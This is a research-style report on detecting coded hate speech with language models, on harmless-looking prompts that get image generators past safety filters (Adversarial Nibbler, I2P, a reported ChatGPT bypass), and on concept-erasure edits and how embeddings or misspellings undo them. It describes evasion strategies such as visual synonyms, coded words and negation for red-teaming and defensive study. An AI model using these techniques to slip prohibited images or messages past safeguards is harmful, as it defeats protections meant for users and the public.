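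| Task | Crowdworkers | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, with examples | Gemini, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether one is present | 66.8% | 85.0% | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Identify it | 49.0% | 59.8% | 71.1% | 75.5% |
| Define it | 47.3% | 54.6% | 67.0% | 73.5% |

The models beat the crowdworkers, but dog whistles are meant to go unnoticed by the general public, so crowdworkers are a weak baseline. The drop in accuracy at each step from detection to definition is more informative. A model sometimes flagged a sentence correctly but picked out some other provocative phrase in it as the dog whistle.

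The models did better with more information. Kruk and colleagues gave them a word, its hidden meaning and about ten sentences that contained it, and asked which sentences used it as a dog whistle. They ran each question several times and kept only the answers that never changed. Up to 96.2% of the uses that GPT-4 then marked as coded were in fact coded, but it missed more coded uses. Gemini's safety system blocked some answers, and another model, Mixtral, declined some questions because the examples contained sensitive words.

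Kruk and colleagues applied this method to a random sample of more than 100,000 passages. The resulting dataset, Silent Signals, has 16,550 examples of 298 dog whistles. When the researchers checked 400 of them by hand, 85.3% were correct, noticeably fewer than in the small test. Some of the errors were dog whistles with a different hidden meaning from the one in the glossary, and counting those as correct raises the figure to 89.4%. Most of the remaining errors were passages that referred to the coded meaning without endorsing it, such as a 2001 speech in the House of Representatives about fears that the campaign against terrorism would become a war against Islam.

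### Searching for dog whistles that nobody has listed

Silent Signals depends on a list of known terms, which goes out of date. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) tested whether software could find terms not on its list. Each method received a collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles in it, and had to find the rest.

The older methods mostly looked for words that appear in similar contexts to known dog whistles. The researchers' own system, EarShot, converts whole posts into embeddings and finds the nearest neighbour of each post that contains a known dog whistle. It then either uses a language model to list the dog whistles in those neighbours, or filters the neighbours for hateful content and extracts keywords from what is left. The scores below, out of 100, combine precision (the share of suggestions that were right) and recall (the share of the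 missing terms found), with more weight on precision.

| Source of posts | Number of posts | Best older method | Best version of EarShot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit examples from Silent Signals | About 16,000 | 5.9 | 23.3 |
| Gab, a far-right social network | About 300,000 | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| Twitter | 7 million | 2.5 | 4.6 |

EarShot scored best on the Reddit collection, where every post contained a dog whistle. On Twitter, a version that asked a small Llama model for a list found 60% of the missing terms, but fewer than 1% of its suggestions were right. A moderator would have to read about a hundred suggestions to find each correct one. The version with the best overall score had a precision of 10% but found only 1.5% of the terms.

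Both figures need some correction. The benchmark counted any suggestion missing from the glossary as an error, even if it was a real dog whistle. But one tweet in seven contained a known term, which made the search easier than it would be in an ordinary feed. EarShot also used small open models, and larger ones might do better. It had the most trouble with emojis, recent coinages, and names and phrases that people also use in many other contexts. The hate filter in one version worsened its results on Gab because it favoured posts with open slurs.

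### Results for newer models

de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, studied two extremist forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynist Incels. Specialists in the rhetoric of these groups judged 3,050 words from each forum and marked those that would suggest that a writer belonged to the group. Seven open models then made the same judgement. The best, Llama 3.3, reached an F1 score of 64.4% on Stormfront and 80.0% on Incels. F1 combines precision and recall with equal weight.

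The difference between the forums is partly an artefact of the test. The specialists had marked 1,401 of the Incels words but only 399 of the Stormfront ones. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored 63% on Incels and 23% on Stormfront, and Llama 3.3 beat those scores by a wider margin on Stormfront. De Kock and colleagues point out that the Incels vocabulary is also easier, because users build many new words from the same few parts.

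Example posts greatly improved models' definitions of in-group terms. Llama 3.3 defined Incels terms correctly 44.7% of the time when given only the term and an explanation of in-group language, and 90.3% of the time when given full instructions and ten posts that used the term. A model can evidently learn a convention from seeing it used, even if its training did not cover it. In the yes-or-no task, however, adding posts made most models find more in-group words but also mistake more ordinary words for in-group ones.

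Firoozfar and colleagues tested how well 2026 models recognize coded posts from TikTok and Bluesky. When the prompt listed no mechanisms, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 correctly classified 78.5% of the posts as coded or not, DeepSeek V4 79.8% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 82.2%. When the prompt described all 11 mechanisms, their accuracy rose to 84.3%, 82.8% and 83.2%, respectively. Simpler classifiers that the researchers trained on labelled posts were about 68% accurate on posts collected with unfamiliar keywords.

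An incomplete list of tricks could be worse than none. When Firoozfar and colleagues replaced their own list with an older one based on disguised names in Chinese, all three models did worse than with no list. Describing the tricks a moderator already knows may make a model more likely to miss others.

The 2026 models were also worse at locating a coded expression than at detecting that a post contained one. GPT-5.4 marked 48.3% of the coded expressions without the list and 62.3% with it. These figures cannot show how much models have improved since GPT-4, because the Silent Signals test used different sentences and covered only dog whistles. They also do not predict accuracy on an ordinary feed. Coded posts made up 44.8% of the sample, partly because the researchers had searched for words that often appear in them.

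### The trade-off between being understood and being detected

A disguise that hides a message from a filter may also hide it from readers. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (May 2026), Jan Fillies, Ronald Robertson and Jeffrey Hancock measured both effects on the same sentences.

They wrote 20 sentences of 10 to 15 words, each containing a common false claim about COVID-19, and checked that GPT-4o classified them all as misinformation. GPT-4o also picked the six words in each sentence that had most influenced its classification. A researcher then altered these words, starting with the most influential, to make five versions of each sentence, with about 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the sentence changed. The researcher did this with seven strategies: respelling a word as a non-word, respelling it as a different real word, abbreviation, emojis, paraphrase, code words and respelling by sound.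 This gave 700 items in total.

Seven models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, performed two tasks on each item. In the detection task, a model classified each statement by whether it contained misinformation. The understanding task required it to reconstruct the original words, and an answer counted as correct if it was more than 95% similar to them.

Fillies and colleagues expected understanding to follow a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. If *d* is the amount of alteration, the share of readers who understand is roughly

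U(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(*d* − β))).

With little alteration, *d* is well below β, the exponential is close to zero, and almost everyone understands. When *d* equals β, the exponential is 1 and U is one half. With more alteration, U falls towards zero, and a larger α makes the fall steeper. The researchers expected detection to fall in the same way, with its own values of α and β.

They call the halfway point for a single reader the "individual majority understandable modulation". Beyond it, the reader cannot follow most of the altered material. The "majority understandable modulation" is the corresponding point for a population, beyond which most people cannot follow most of it. (A formal definition in the appendix averages the threshold over texts instead.) Shared background raises β, so regular users of a forum can follow more heavily altered language than a newcomer. A person trying to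 spread a banned message wants to maximise

U(*d*) × (1 − D(*d*)),

where D is the chance of detection. This product is large only if a text is altered enough to escape the filter but not so much that readers lose the meaning.

The table shows both thresholds for GPT-4o-mini, measured in altered words. Fractional values come from the fitted curves, and "above 5" means the model did not reach the threshold within the five levels tested.

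| Strategy | Half of statements escape detection | Fewer than half reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| Respelling into a non-word | Above 5 | Above 5 |
| Respelling into a different real word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Abbreviation | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Emojis | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.85 |
| Respelling by sound | Above 5 | Above 5 |

For code words, the fitted detection curve has a steepness of 1.48 and a midpoint of 2.71. After one code word, the share of statements that escape detection by GPT-4o-mini is therefore 1 / (1 + e^(1.48 × 1.71)), or about 7%. The model reconstructed the missing word only 40% of the time, so if escaping detection and being understood were independent, only about 3% of statements (0.07 × 0.40) would do both. A second code word raises the share that escapes to about 26%, but the fitted curve for reconstruction is then close to zero. In both cases,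 few statements would escape detection and still be understood by a reader who doesn't know the code.

An appendix to the study gives the detection threshold for the same model and strategy as 3.70 instead of 2.71, without explaining the difference. At either threshold, GPT-4o-mini stopped recovering the words well before it stopped flagging the statements. The other six models did the same with code words. Their reconstruction thresholds ranged from 0.5 to 1.2 words and their detection thresholds from 1.7 to 2.7.

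The models could therefore flag a text without decoding it, possibly because the unaltered words were enough. A sentence about masks and oxygen resembles a familiar false claim even if one noun makes no sense. If this explanation is right, a moderation system could catch a post containing a new code word but could not explain the word to the user or a human reviewer.

Less encouraging explanations fit the results equally well. Replacing a word with an unrelated one often makes a sentence literally false, and the prompt asked only whether the statement contained misinformation. The models may also have flagged sentences because their wording was odd. All 20 original sentences were misinformation, so the experiment could not measure a false-positive rate. To rule out these explanations, researchers would have to alter true sentences in the same way and see how many the models flagged. Detectors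 that read a model's representations need the same check, because a high score does not necessarily mean that the model has identified the hidden subject.

The reconstruction task is also a strict test of understanding, especially for paraphrases. Someone who reads about "the toy from the snow scene" in *Citizen Kane* may know which object is meant without guessing that the original word was "sled". The low threshold for paraphrase may therefore reflect the scoring more than a loss of meaning.

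Detection fell significantly as alteration increased in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, and reconstruction fell in 33. The logistic curve fitted most of the detection results well, but not those for respelling into non-words or by sound, where detection hardly declined for many models. Each curve was fitted to only six points, including the one for the unaltered sentences. The study covers one topic in one language, and a researcher invented the alterations, whereas real algospeak develops among the people who use it.

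Most importantly, the study included no human readers. The models had to guess the meaning of code words that no community had ever used. Regular users of a real code would have a much higher β than outsiders, and might still understand a message long after a filter could no longer interpret it. A successful dog whistle depends on this difference, so the study is probably better evidence of how outsiders cope with an unfamiliar code than of how well a code works within a group.

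### Why a filter cannot simply block the word

A platform that banned every dog whistle it identified would also block innocent posts, because most entries in the 2023 glossary have a harmless literal meaning, which may be the more common one. Antisemites use "the Federal Reserve" as a code, for example, but a filter that blocked it would remove much ordinary financial news. Some entries come from the groups they target. Mendelsohn and colleagues mention a Yiddish word adopted by antisemites and an African American English phrase adopted by racists. Blocking these would penalise people whom the filter is supposed to protect.

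In Silent Signals, GPT-4 kept as coded uses about one in six of the sampled passages that contained a glossary term. If that were the true share, blocking the terms would remove about five other passages for every dog whistle. The true share could be higher, because the researchers discarded every passage for which GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers. It could be lower on most of the internet, because they deliberately chose controversial Reddit forums.

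Some covert dog whistles are phrases that people need for ordinary political debate, so a platform could not reasonably ban them. Saul describes an experiment in which a political advertisement criticising wasteful government spending strengthened the link between viewers' racial resentment and their choice of candidate, even in a version whose pictures had nothing to do with race. Saul concludes that "government spending" has itself become a racial dog whistle in the United States.

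Blocking a word also removes posts that expose its second meaning. The Horton advertisement lost some of its power when Jackson called it racist and viewers began to think consciously about race. A keyword filter would treat a post making such an accusation the same as one repeating the dog whistle.

A detector that used context could avoid many of these errors, but it would also expose people who have good reasons to write in code. Some do it to avoid censorship by authoritarian governments, and members of marginalised groups sometimes do it for safety. Sasse and colleagues acknowledge that their system could reveal coded language that protects activists and might wrongly flag minority speech more often than other speech. They recommend that people review its output before a platform relies on it.

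## Harmless-looking prompts that people wrote for image generators

An image generator can produce a forbidden picture from a prompt that few readers would object to. Whether or not the writer intended this, a text filter has little to detect, because the forbidden subject appears only in the picture.

### Resemblance and association

Things with unrelated names can look alike in a picture. If the film site blocks the word "sled", a user can ask for a low wooden seat on two curved runners, and the generator will probably draw a sled. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* calls harmless words that produce restricted pictures "visual synonyms" and describes them as a weakness of classifiers that check prompts.

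Association can have the same effect without anyone intending it. A generator learns from captioned pictures which things tend to appear together, so a prompt for children on a snowy hill may produce a sled that nobody asked for. In a more troubling case, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, gave Stable Diffusion a short, neutral prompt about the human body and changed only the name of the country, which a text filter can hardly block. They generated 100 images for each of 50 countries. On average, 35% of the images showed nudity, but for Japan the figure was over 75%. The training data had a similar slant. Of the 100 training images that best matched the prompt for Japan, 90% were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across the countries.

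### The Adversarial Nibbler challenge

AI companies look for such failures by red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, usually with their own staff or contractors. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Parrish, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) instead proposed a public competition to find prompts that looked safe but led to unsafe images. The competition sought both "subversive" prompts, written to trick a filter, and "benign" ones that went wrong unexpectedly. Both kinds are adversarial prompts, meaning inputs that a person or an algorithm found by searching for ways to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent.

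*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round, which ran from July to October 2023. A volunteer typed a prompt and received up to 12 images from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, without learning which model made each image. Volunteers who found a harmful image could submit it with the prompt. They then named the strategy, the type of harm and any group the image targeted, and reworded the prompt to describe the harm openly.

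Five raters from a pool of fourteen professionals checked each submission. The volunteer earned 0.2 points for every rater who judged the prompt safe and the image unsafe. Volunteers whose submissions were more varied scored higher. The organisers also included items with known answers, on which the raters were right 92% of the time about images and 82% about prompts.

214 people tried at least one prompt, and 88 of them submitted 1,518 pairs of prompts and images. One volunteer supplied about 37% of the pairs, so the counts below partly reflect one person's interests. A submission could have more than one type of failure.

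| Type of failure | Volunteer's label | At least 1 of 5 raters | At least 3 of 5 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |
| Other | 94 | 278 | 38 |

The raters saw nudity about as often as the volunteers did, but a majority agreed on a stereotype in only three cases. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds affect what they see as a stereotype, and the raters were probably less diverse than the volunteers. A single picture is also weak evidence of a stereotype, which may become obvious only when a model draws the same thing every time.

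Volunteers often could not explain why a prompt had worked, and they marked half of the submissions as using no particular strategy. They reported sensitive terms, such as the names of ethnic or religious groups, in 24% of submissions, visual resemblance in 14%, combinations of individually harmless things in 11%, and coded language in 10%. At least three of the five raters identified coded language in 336 submissions, whereas the volunteers had reported it in 147.

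After reading the volunteers' comments, the researchers added two broader groups of strategies. The first is word play, which includes descriptions of how something looks, negations that models tend to ignore, and vague phrases that leave a model to fill in the details. The second exploits gaps in a model's coverage of religion, culture and history.

*From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the challenge collected 6,105 prompts over four rounds, or 3,748 without duplicates. The sexual category was eight times as large as the hate category.

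### What the text filters missed

For the first round, Quaye and colleagues also ran text classifiers on the submitted prompts and image classifiers on the pictures. The raters judged about 71% of the pictures unsafe. The published figures imply that the text classifiers flagged the prompts behind only about 20% of these unsafe pictures, while the image classifiers flagged 86% of those pictures.

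The text classifiers flagged a larger share, about 32%, of the prompts whose pictures the raters considered safe, so a flagged prompt in this collection was less likely than an unflagged one to have produced an unsafe picture. This does not show that text filters are useless, because the organisers had asked for prompts that looked safe, and the collection therefore contains few of the openly harmful prompts that such filters catch best. The image classifiers also made errors, flagging about 13% of the pictures that the raters considered safe.

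Many of the prompts did not look harmless to people. For 48% of the submissions, fewer than three of the five raters called the prompt safe, and the text classifiers missed 69% of these prompts. Only about 31% of submissions combined a prompt that most raters called safe with a picture that most did not call safe. Quaye and colleagues think the raters noticed clues to the writer's intention that the classifiers missed. If so, a better text filter could stop some of the prompts that the classifiers missed, but it would have trouble with those that also looked safe to the raters.

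### The I2P benchmark

I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts", collects prompts that Stable Diffusion users wrote for their own purposes, whereas the Nibbler volunteers were trying to cause failures. Schramowski and colleagues chose 26 search terms covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They entered each term on Lexica, a website that stored generated images with their prompts, and took the prompts for the top 250 images. After removing duplicates, they had 4,703 prompts. Lexica ranked results by how well the image matched the search term, so a prompt could enter the collection without mentioning what its image showed.

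Perspective API rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic. But when Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated ten images from each prompt, two image classifiers together flagged 39% of the images as inappropriate. The share of prompts that mention something forbidden is probably well above 1.5%, because a prompt can calmly describe a killing without being toxic. For example, one I2P prompt reproduced in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) openly describes an assassin attacking a victim.

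The 39% is probably too high, though, because the classifiers also flagged some harmless images, roughly 9% of them by Schramowski and colleagues' estimate. If the classifiers missed nothing, the true share of inappropriate images would be (0.39 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09), or about 33%.

Many I2P prompts do not name the concept that a researcher wants to erase, so they can expose an edit that has only changed how the model responds to a particular word. The benchmark also stores the random starting point and other settings for each prompt, so a researcher can generate an image before and after an edit under the same conditions and attribute any difference to the edit. Researchers were still using I2P in 2026 to test safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, although much newer generators were available.

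### Extending human prompts with AI

Collecting prompts through competitions takes months, so for *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye and colleagues used language models to write more. They selected 1,000 Nibbler prompts, 250 for each type of failure, and sorted the human writers' strategies into seven kinds: coded language, double meanings, negation, vagueness, visual resemblance, changes of demographic group and changes of place. Four language models each wrote five variants of every prompt for every strategy. From each group of 20 variants, software selected four that differed from one another. The models refused some requests, which left 27,650 new prompts.

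Five older generators, including DALL-E 2, each made one image from every new prompt. The table shows the share of images that three classifiers flagged. NudeNet detects nudity, Stable Diffusion's safety filter looks for a list of mainly sexual concepts, and Q16 covers a broader range of inappropriate content.

| Source of the prompts | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion filter | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% |
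| AI, given a human prompt and a strategy | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% |
| AI, given only a human prompt | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% |
| AI, given only a strategy | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% |

Quaye and colleagues describe the new prompts and the human-written ones as comparably successful. The averages across the three classifiers are similar, at 26% and 25%, but only because a large rise on one classifier offset falls on the other two.

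The comparison also favours the human prompts, because it included only those of their images that volunteers had picked out as harmful, but every image from the new prompts. The AI variants may therefore have produced unsafe images more often, relative to the human prompts, than the NudeNet and Q16 results suggest. But the rise on the Stable Diffusion filter is doubtful too. That filter flagged 41% of the images derived from prompts about stereotypes and 40% of those from sexual prompts. A filter for mainly sexual content should show a larger difference, so some of the flags may be false positives. The AI variants clearly still produced unsafe images, but it is impossible to tell from the study whether they did so as often as the originals.

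The evidence for greater variety is stronger, at least for geography. The new prompts named 535 different places, up from 58. Shannon entropy, which also reflects how evenly the places occur, rose from 5.28 to 7.48, equivalent to going from 39 equally common places to nearly 180. Some increase was inevitable, since the new collection was almost 28 times as large and one of the seven strategies was to change the place. However, a much smaller set of 1,050 prompts that the models wrote from strategies alone still named 130 places. All seven strategies came from people, so the study does not show whether the models could invent new kinds of evasion.

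### Why successful prompts give no failure rate

In the first round of Nibbler, volunteers tried about 12,000 different prompts and submitted about 1,240. This one-in-ten ratio doesn't measure how often prompts lead to unsafe images, because the volunteers were looking for failures, could keep revising a prompt until it worked, and had up to 12 images to choose from each time. I2P's 39% has a similar problem, because Schramowski and colleagues chose prompts whose earlier images had matched a search for inappropriate content.

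To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, researchers would need to check every image generated from a random sample of ordinary prompts. Even a tiny rate matters because people create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If one in a million were unsafe and got past every check, users would receive 4,000 such images a week.

Another limitation is that companies have replaced the generators that the Nibbler volunteers tested, so a prompt that worked in 2023 may fail now. The collection is better evidence of the kinds of prompts that can produce unsafe images than of how often they do so today.

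### Evaluations of newer generators

Newer generators follow language better, which can make indirect prompts more effective. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, compared two Stable Diffusion 3.5 models with five generators built on multimodal language models, which process both text and images. They used 1,184 prompts, including 220 from I2P, and turned off all external filters. On an additional set of longer, more descriptive prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced unsafe images 28% of the time, compared with 61% for Janus Pro, one of the multimodal models.

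Part of the difference arose because Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large failed to understand some prompts. In a test with 50 complex prompts, 80% of its images were garbled, compared with none from Janus Pro. The safety classifier marked almost all the garbled images as safe. Replacing the offensive words with harmless ones hardly changed the result, so Stable Diffusion was apparently struggling with the sentences rather than refusing the subject. Many of these prompts were openly offensive, but a model that understands more should also be better at drawing what an indirect prompt implies.

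With commercial filters switched on, failures can be much rarer. In tests that OpenAI published in September 2026, just over 1% of provocative prompts produced a forbidden image that users would have seen. This was not a statistically significant improvement on the previous version's 1.64%, and OpenAI notes that the figures do not represent ordinary traffic. *A Safety Report*, published in January 2026, rated only 52% of the results from Google's Nano Banana Pro and 40% of those from ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 as safe. The two evaluations used different prompts, so they cannot be used to rank the companies.

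A case from June 2026 is closer to what the Nibbler volunteers did. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) reports that the security company Mindgard got ChatGPT to produce violent and sexually explicit images by slightly changing a popular humorous prompt. CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* notes that the altered prompts did not explicitly ask for such content. OpenAI added safeguards, but the researchers said small changes could still get around them. The case shows that harmless-looking prompts could still defeat a widely used system in 2026, but not how often.

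Sometimes an image looks more harmless than the prompt that produced it. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recent generators on 669 requests for images that could support harmful acts, such as forged records or diagrams of dangerous procedures. Each request had a clear harmful aim, but the generators refused only 2.45% on average. Existing safety detectors given only the finished images recognised between 1.6% and 44% of the harmful ones. One detector, Llama Guard 4, flagged 14.6% from the image alone and 43% when it also received the prompt.

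Zhu and colleagues did better by having GPT-5.4 check what each image could be used for. This method caught 90.8% of the harmful images and flagged none of 200 harmless ones. However, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless images would have a 13% chance of flagging none of the 200.

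## How erasure methods change an image generator

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can check every prompt and picture, but it loses that control if it publishes the model's weights. Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images, but anyone with a copy of the model can delete it. Developers can instead leave unwanted images out of the training data, but this takes a lot of computation and does not always work. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) report that training a version of Stable Diffusion on filtered data took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time. Given the I2P prompts, that version still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. They therefore proposed editing the finished model, which takes far less computation.

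Kim and Qi divide the available methods into fine-tuning, closed-form editing, and interventions during image generation. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights through many small training steps, while closed-form editing calculates new weights directly. Interventions steer the model as it generates an image but leave its weights unchanged, so strictly speaking they suppress a concept without erasing it. Steering is still the best place to start, because the best-known erasure method uses the same arithmetic.

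### Steering the model while it draws

Ordinary guidance exaggerates the difference between the noise predictions with and without the prompt. A negative prompt changes what the generator compares the prompt with. As Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *STEREO*, explain, it replaces the empty prompt with a description of the unwanted concept. If *p* is the user's prompt and *s* is "sled", the prediction becomes

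Φ(*z*ₜ, *s*) + α [Φ(*z*ₜ, *p*) − Φ(*z*ₜ, *s*)].

The generator now exaggerates the difference between the user's prompt and a sled, which pulls the picture away from sleds.

Safe Latent Diffusion, the method that Schramowski and colleagues published together with I2P, keeps the empty prompt and adds a correction γ:

Φ(*z*ₜ, ∅) + α [Φ(*z*ₜ, *p*) − Φ(*z*ₜ, ∅) − γ], where γ = μ [Φ(*z*ₜ, *s*) − Φ(*z*ₜ, ∅)].

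Here *s* is a text that lists 20 unwanted subjects, including violence, nudity and theft. The scale μ can differ for each number in the prediction. μ is zero wherever the number for the user's prompt exceeds the number for *s* by at least a set threshold, so the correction applies only where the prompt seems to lead towards the listed subjects. The operator can skip the correction in the first few steps, which preserves more of the picture's composition but changes less of its content.

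Safe Latent Diffusion corrects the model's noise predictions and doesn't look for particular words in the user's prompt. If a coded description of a sled leads to much the same noise prediction as the word itself, the correction should work against both. But the model can still draw a sled without the correction, and a person running their own copy can leave it out.

### Training the correction into the weights

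Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues wanted a model that would steer away from a concept without any help at generation time. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), starts from the idea that an image should become less likely the more clearly it shows the concept:

P(*x*) ∝ P₀(*x*) / P₀(*c* | *x*)^η.

P₀(*x*) is the probability that the original model produces image *x*, P₀(*c* | *x*) is the probability that *x* shows the concept *c*, and η sets the strength of the edit. Suppose the original model is equally likely to produce two images, one with a 90% probability of showing a sled and one with a 10% probability. If η is 1, the edit divides the first image's probability by 0.9 and the second's by 0.1, which makes the first one-ninth as likely as the second.

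A diffusion model doesn't calculate these probabilities, but its noise predictions indicate how to change an image to make it more probable. The researchers used this link to turn the formula into a training objective. ESD adjusts the weights to minimise

‖Φ(*z*ₜ, *c*) − {Φ₀(*z*ₜ, ∅) − η [Φ₀(*z*ₜ, *c*) − Φ₀(*z*ₜ, ∅)]}‖².

- Φ is the noise prediction of the copy being trained.
- Φ₀ is the prediction of the original model, whose weights stay frozen.
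- *z*ₜ is the unfinished, noisy picture at step *t*.
- *c* is the embedding of the text that names the concept.
- ∅ is the empty prompt.
- η is the strength of the push away from the concept.
- ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two predictions.

The expression in curly brackets is the training target. It resembles ordinary guidance with the sign reversed, because it starts from the prediction without a prompt and moves away from the concept.

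At each training step, the copy partly denoises a random starting point using the concept's name as the prompt. The frozen model then makes two predictions for that partly denoised image, one with the name and one without, and these are combined to give the copy's training target. ESD needs no outside images. The researchers used 1,000 of these steps per concept.

In this invented example, each prediction has two numbers, whereas a real one has thousands. Suppose the frozen model predicts (1, 2) with no prompt and (3, 1) for "sled", so the word adds (2, −1). With η = 1, the target is (1, 2) − (2, −1) = (−1, 3), which makes the word move the prediction equally far in the opposite direction. Suppose also that a description of a sled that doesn't use the word originally gave (2.8, 1.1), almost the same as the word. The table shows what happens if training changes only the response to the word.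 The last two columns apply ordinary guidance with α = 3.

| Prompt | Prediction before | Prediction after | Guided result before | Guided result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sled" | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | (7, −1) | (−5, 5) |
| Description of a sled | (2.8, 1.1) | (2.8, 1.1) | (6.4, −0.7) | (6.4, −0.7) |

The training error for "sled" has fallen from 20 to 0, but the description still produces nearly the same result as the word did before training. The probability formula would make every picture of a sled less likely, whatever the prompt, whereas the training objective applies this change only to the prediction for *c*. In a real network, different prompts share weights, so training on a name also affects descriptions, but the objective does not determine how much.

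The effect also depends on which weights the developer trains. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the network. When Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues used it to erase Van Gogh's style, it removed the style from images whose prompts named him and barely affected images in other artists' styles. Another version, ESD-u, changes the remaining layers, which help to draw a car whether or not the prompt contains the word "car". ESD-u also removed aspects of Van Gogh's style from images in other artists' styles. The researchers recommend it for erasing nudity, which should disappear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

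They also wrote that users could not circumvent the edit even with access to the weights. Within months, *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) contradicted this by showing that specially trained embeddings could recover erased concepts.

### Replacing the concept with something else

ESD moves the model away from a concept without specifying what it should draw instead. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which the developer chooses a replacement, called the anchor concept. For Grumpy Cat, a cat famous on the internet, the anchor is "cat". The model receives a noisy picture of an ordinary cat and predicts the noise twice, once with a prompt containing "cat" and once with the same prompt containing "Grumpy Cat" instead. Training then brings the prediction for "Grumpy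 Cat" closer to the one for "cat". The training takes about five minutes per concept.

When Kumari and colleagues trained only the text embedding, a small misspelling of the erased cat's name was enough to make the model generate the cat again, much as a respelled word gets past a blacklist. Training the cross-attention layers made the edit robust to such misspellings.

The researchers also tried to remove memorised images, which are near-copies of particular training pictures. They used ChatGPT to write alternative prompts as anchors, but many of these still produced the memorised image, so they had to add the three worst to the prompts they were erasing. Several wordings can evidently produce the same picture, and a developer has to find them before training against them.

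Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, also replace one concept with another, but they calculate the new weights directly. Their method, UCE, changes only the cross-attention layers. Each of these layers multiplies a word's embedding *c* by two weight matrices to produce a "key" and a "value". The layer compares the key with the unfinished picture to determine where the word applies, and adds the value there.

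For each matrix *W*₀, UCE finds a new matrix *W* that minimises

Σ ‖*W c*ᵢ − *W*₀ *c*ᵢ\*‖² + Σ ‖*W c*ⱼ − *W*₀ *c*ⱼ‖².

The first sum makes the new output for each concept to erase, *c*ᵢ, match the old output for its replacement, *c*ᵢ\*, such as "art" for an artist's name or the empty prompt for nudity. The second sum keeps the outputs for the concepts to preserve, *c*ⱼ, the same. An earlier method without such a list risked side effects. For example, an edit that made pictures of doctors female could also make pictures of teachers female.

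Because both sums contain only squared errors, the best matrix has an exact formula:

*W* = (Σ *W*₀ *c*ᵢ\* *c*ᵢᵀ + Σ *W*₀ *c*ⱼ *c*ⱼᵀ) (Σ *c*ᵢ *c*ᵢᵀ + Σ *c*ⱼ *c*ⱼᵀ)⁻¹,

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row and ⁻¹ is the matrix inverse. The calculation takes less than a minute.

Another invented example, with three-number embeddings and two-number outputs, shows what the edit leaves unchanged. The developer changes the matrix as little as possible while making "sled" produce the output for "toy" and keeping the output for "toy" the same.

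| Text | Embedding | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sled" | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| "Toy" | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Description of a sled | (0, 0, 1) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) |

The description is unaffected because its embedding has nothing in common with the two the developer listed. Real embeddings overlap, so editing a name usually shifts related descriptions somewhat.

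Some of these methods also work on newer generators. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE works on any model whose cross-attention uses such matrices. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of ESD for flow-matching models, which predict the direction from noise to picture instead of the noise. This version also suppresses attention at the positions in the prompt where the concept's name appears, but this suppression has no effect if the prompt doesn't contain the name.

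### Making the concept less likely

Gradient ascent reverses normal training for pictures of the unwanted concept. It raises the model's prediction error on them, so the model gets worse at drawing the concept. Kumari and colleagues tested this approach for comparison, using an objective that minimises

max(1 − *L*, 0) + λ ‖θ − θ₀‖,

where *L* is the prediction error on pictures of the concept, θ stands for the weights being trained and θ₀ for the original ones. The first part pushes the error up until it reaches 1. The second part limits how far the weights move, with λ setting its importance. In their tests the model also got worse at drawing related concepts, which is why they preferred to use an anchor.

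Task vectors reach a similar result indirectly. A developer trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better, records how each weight changed, and moves the original weights in the opposite direction. If training raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.56, subtracting the full change from the original weight gives 0.44.

### Editing a name or removing an ability

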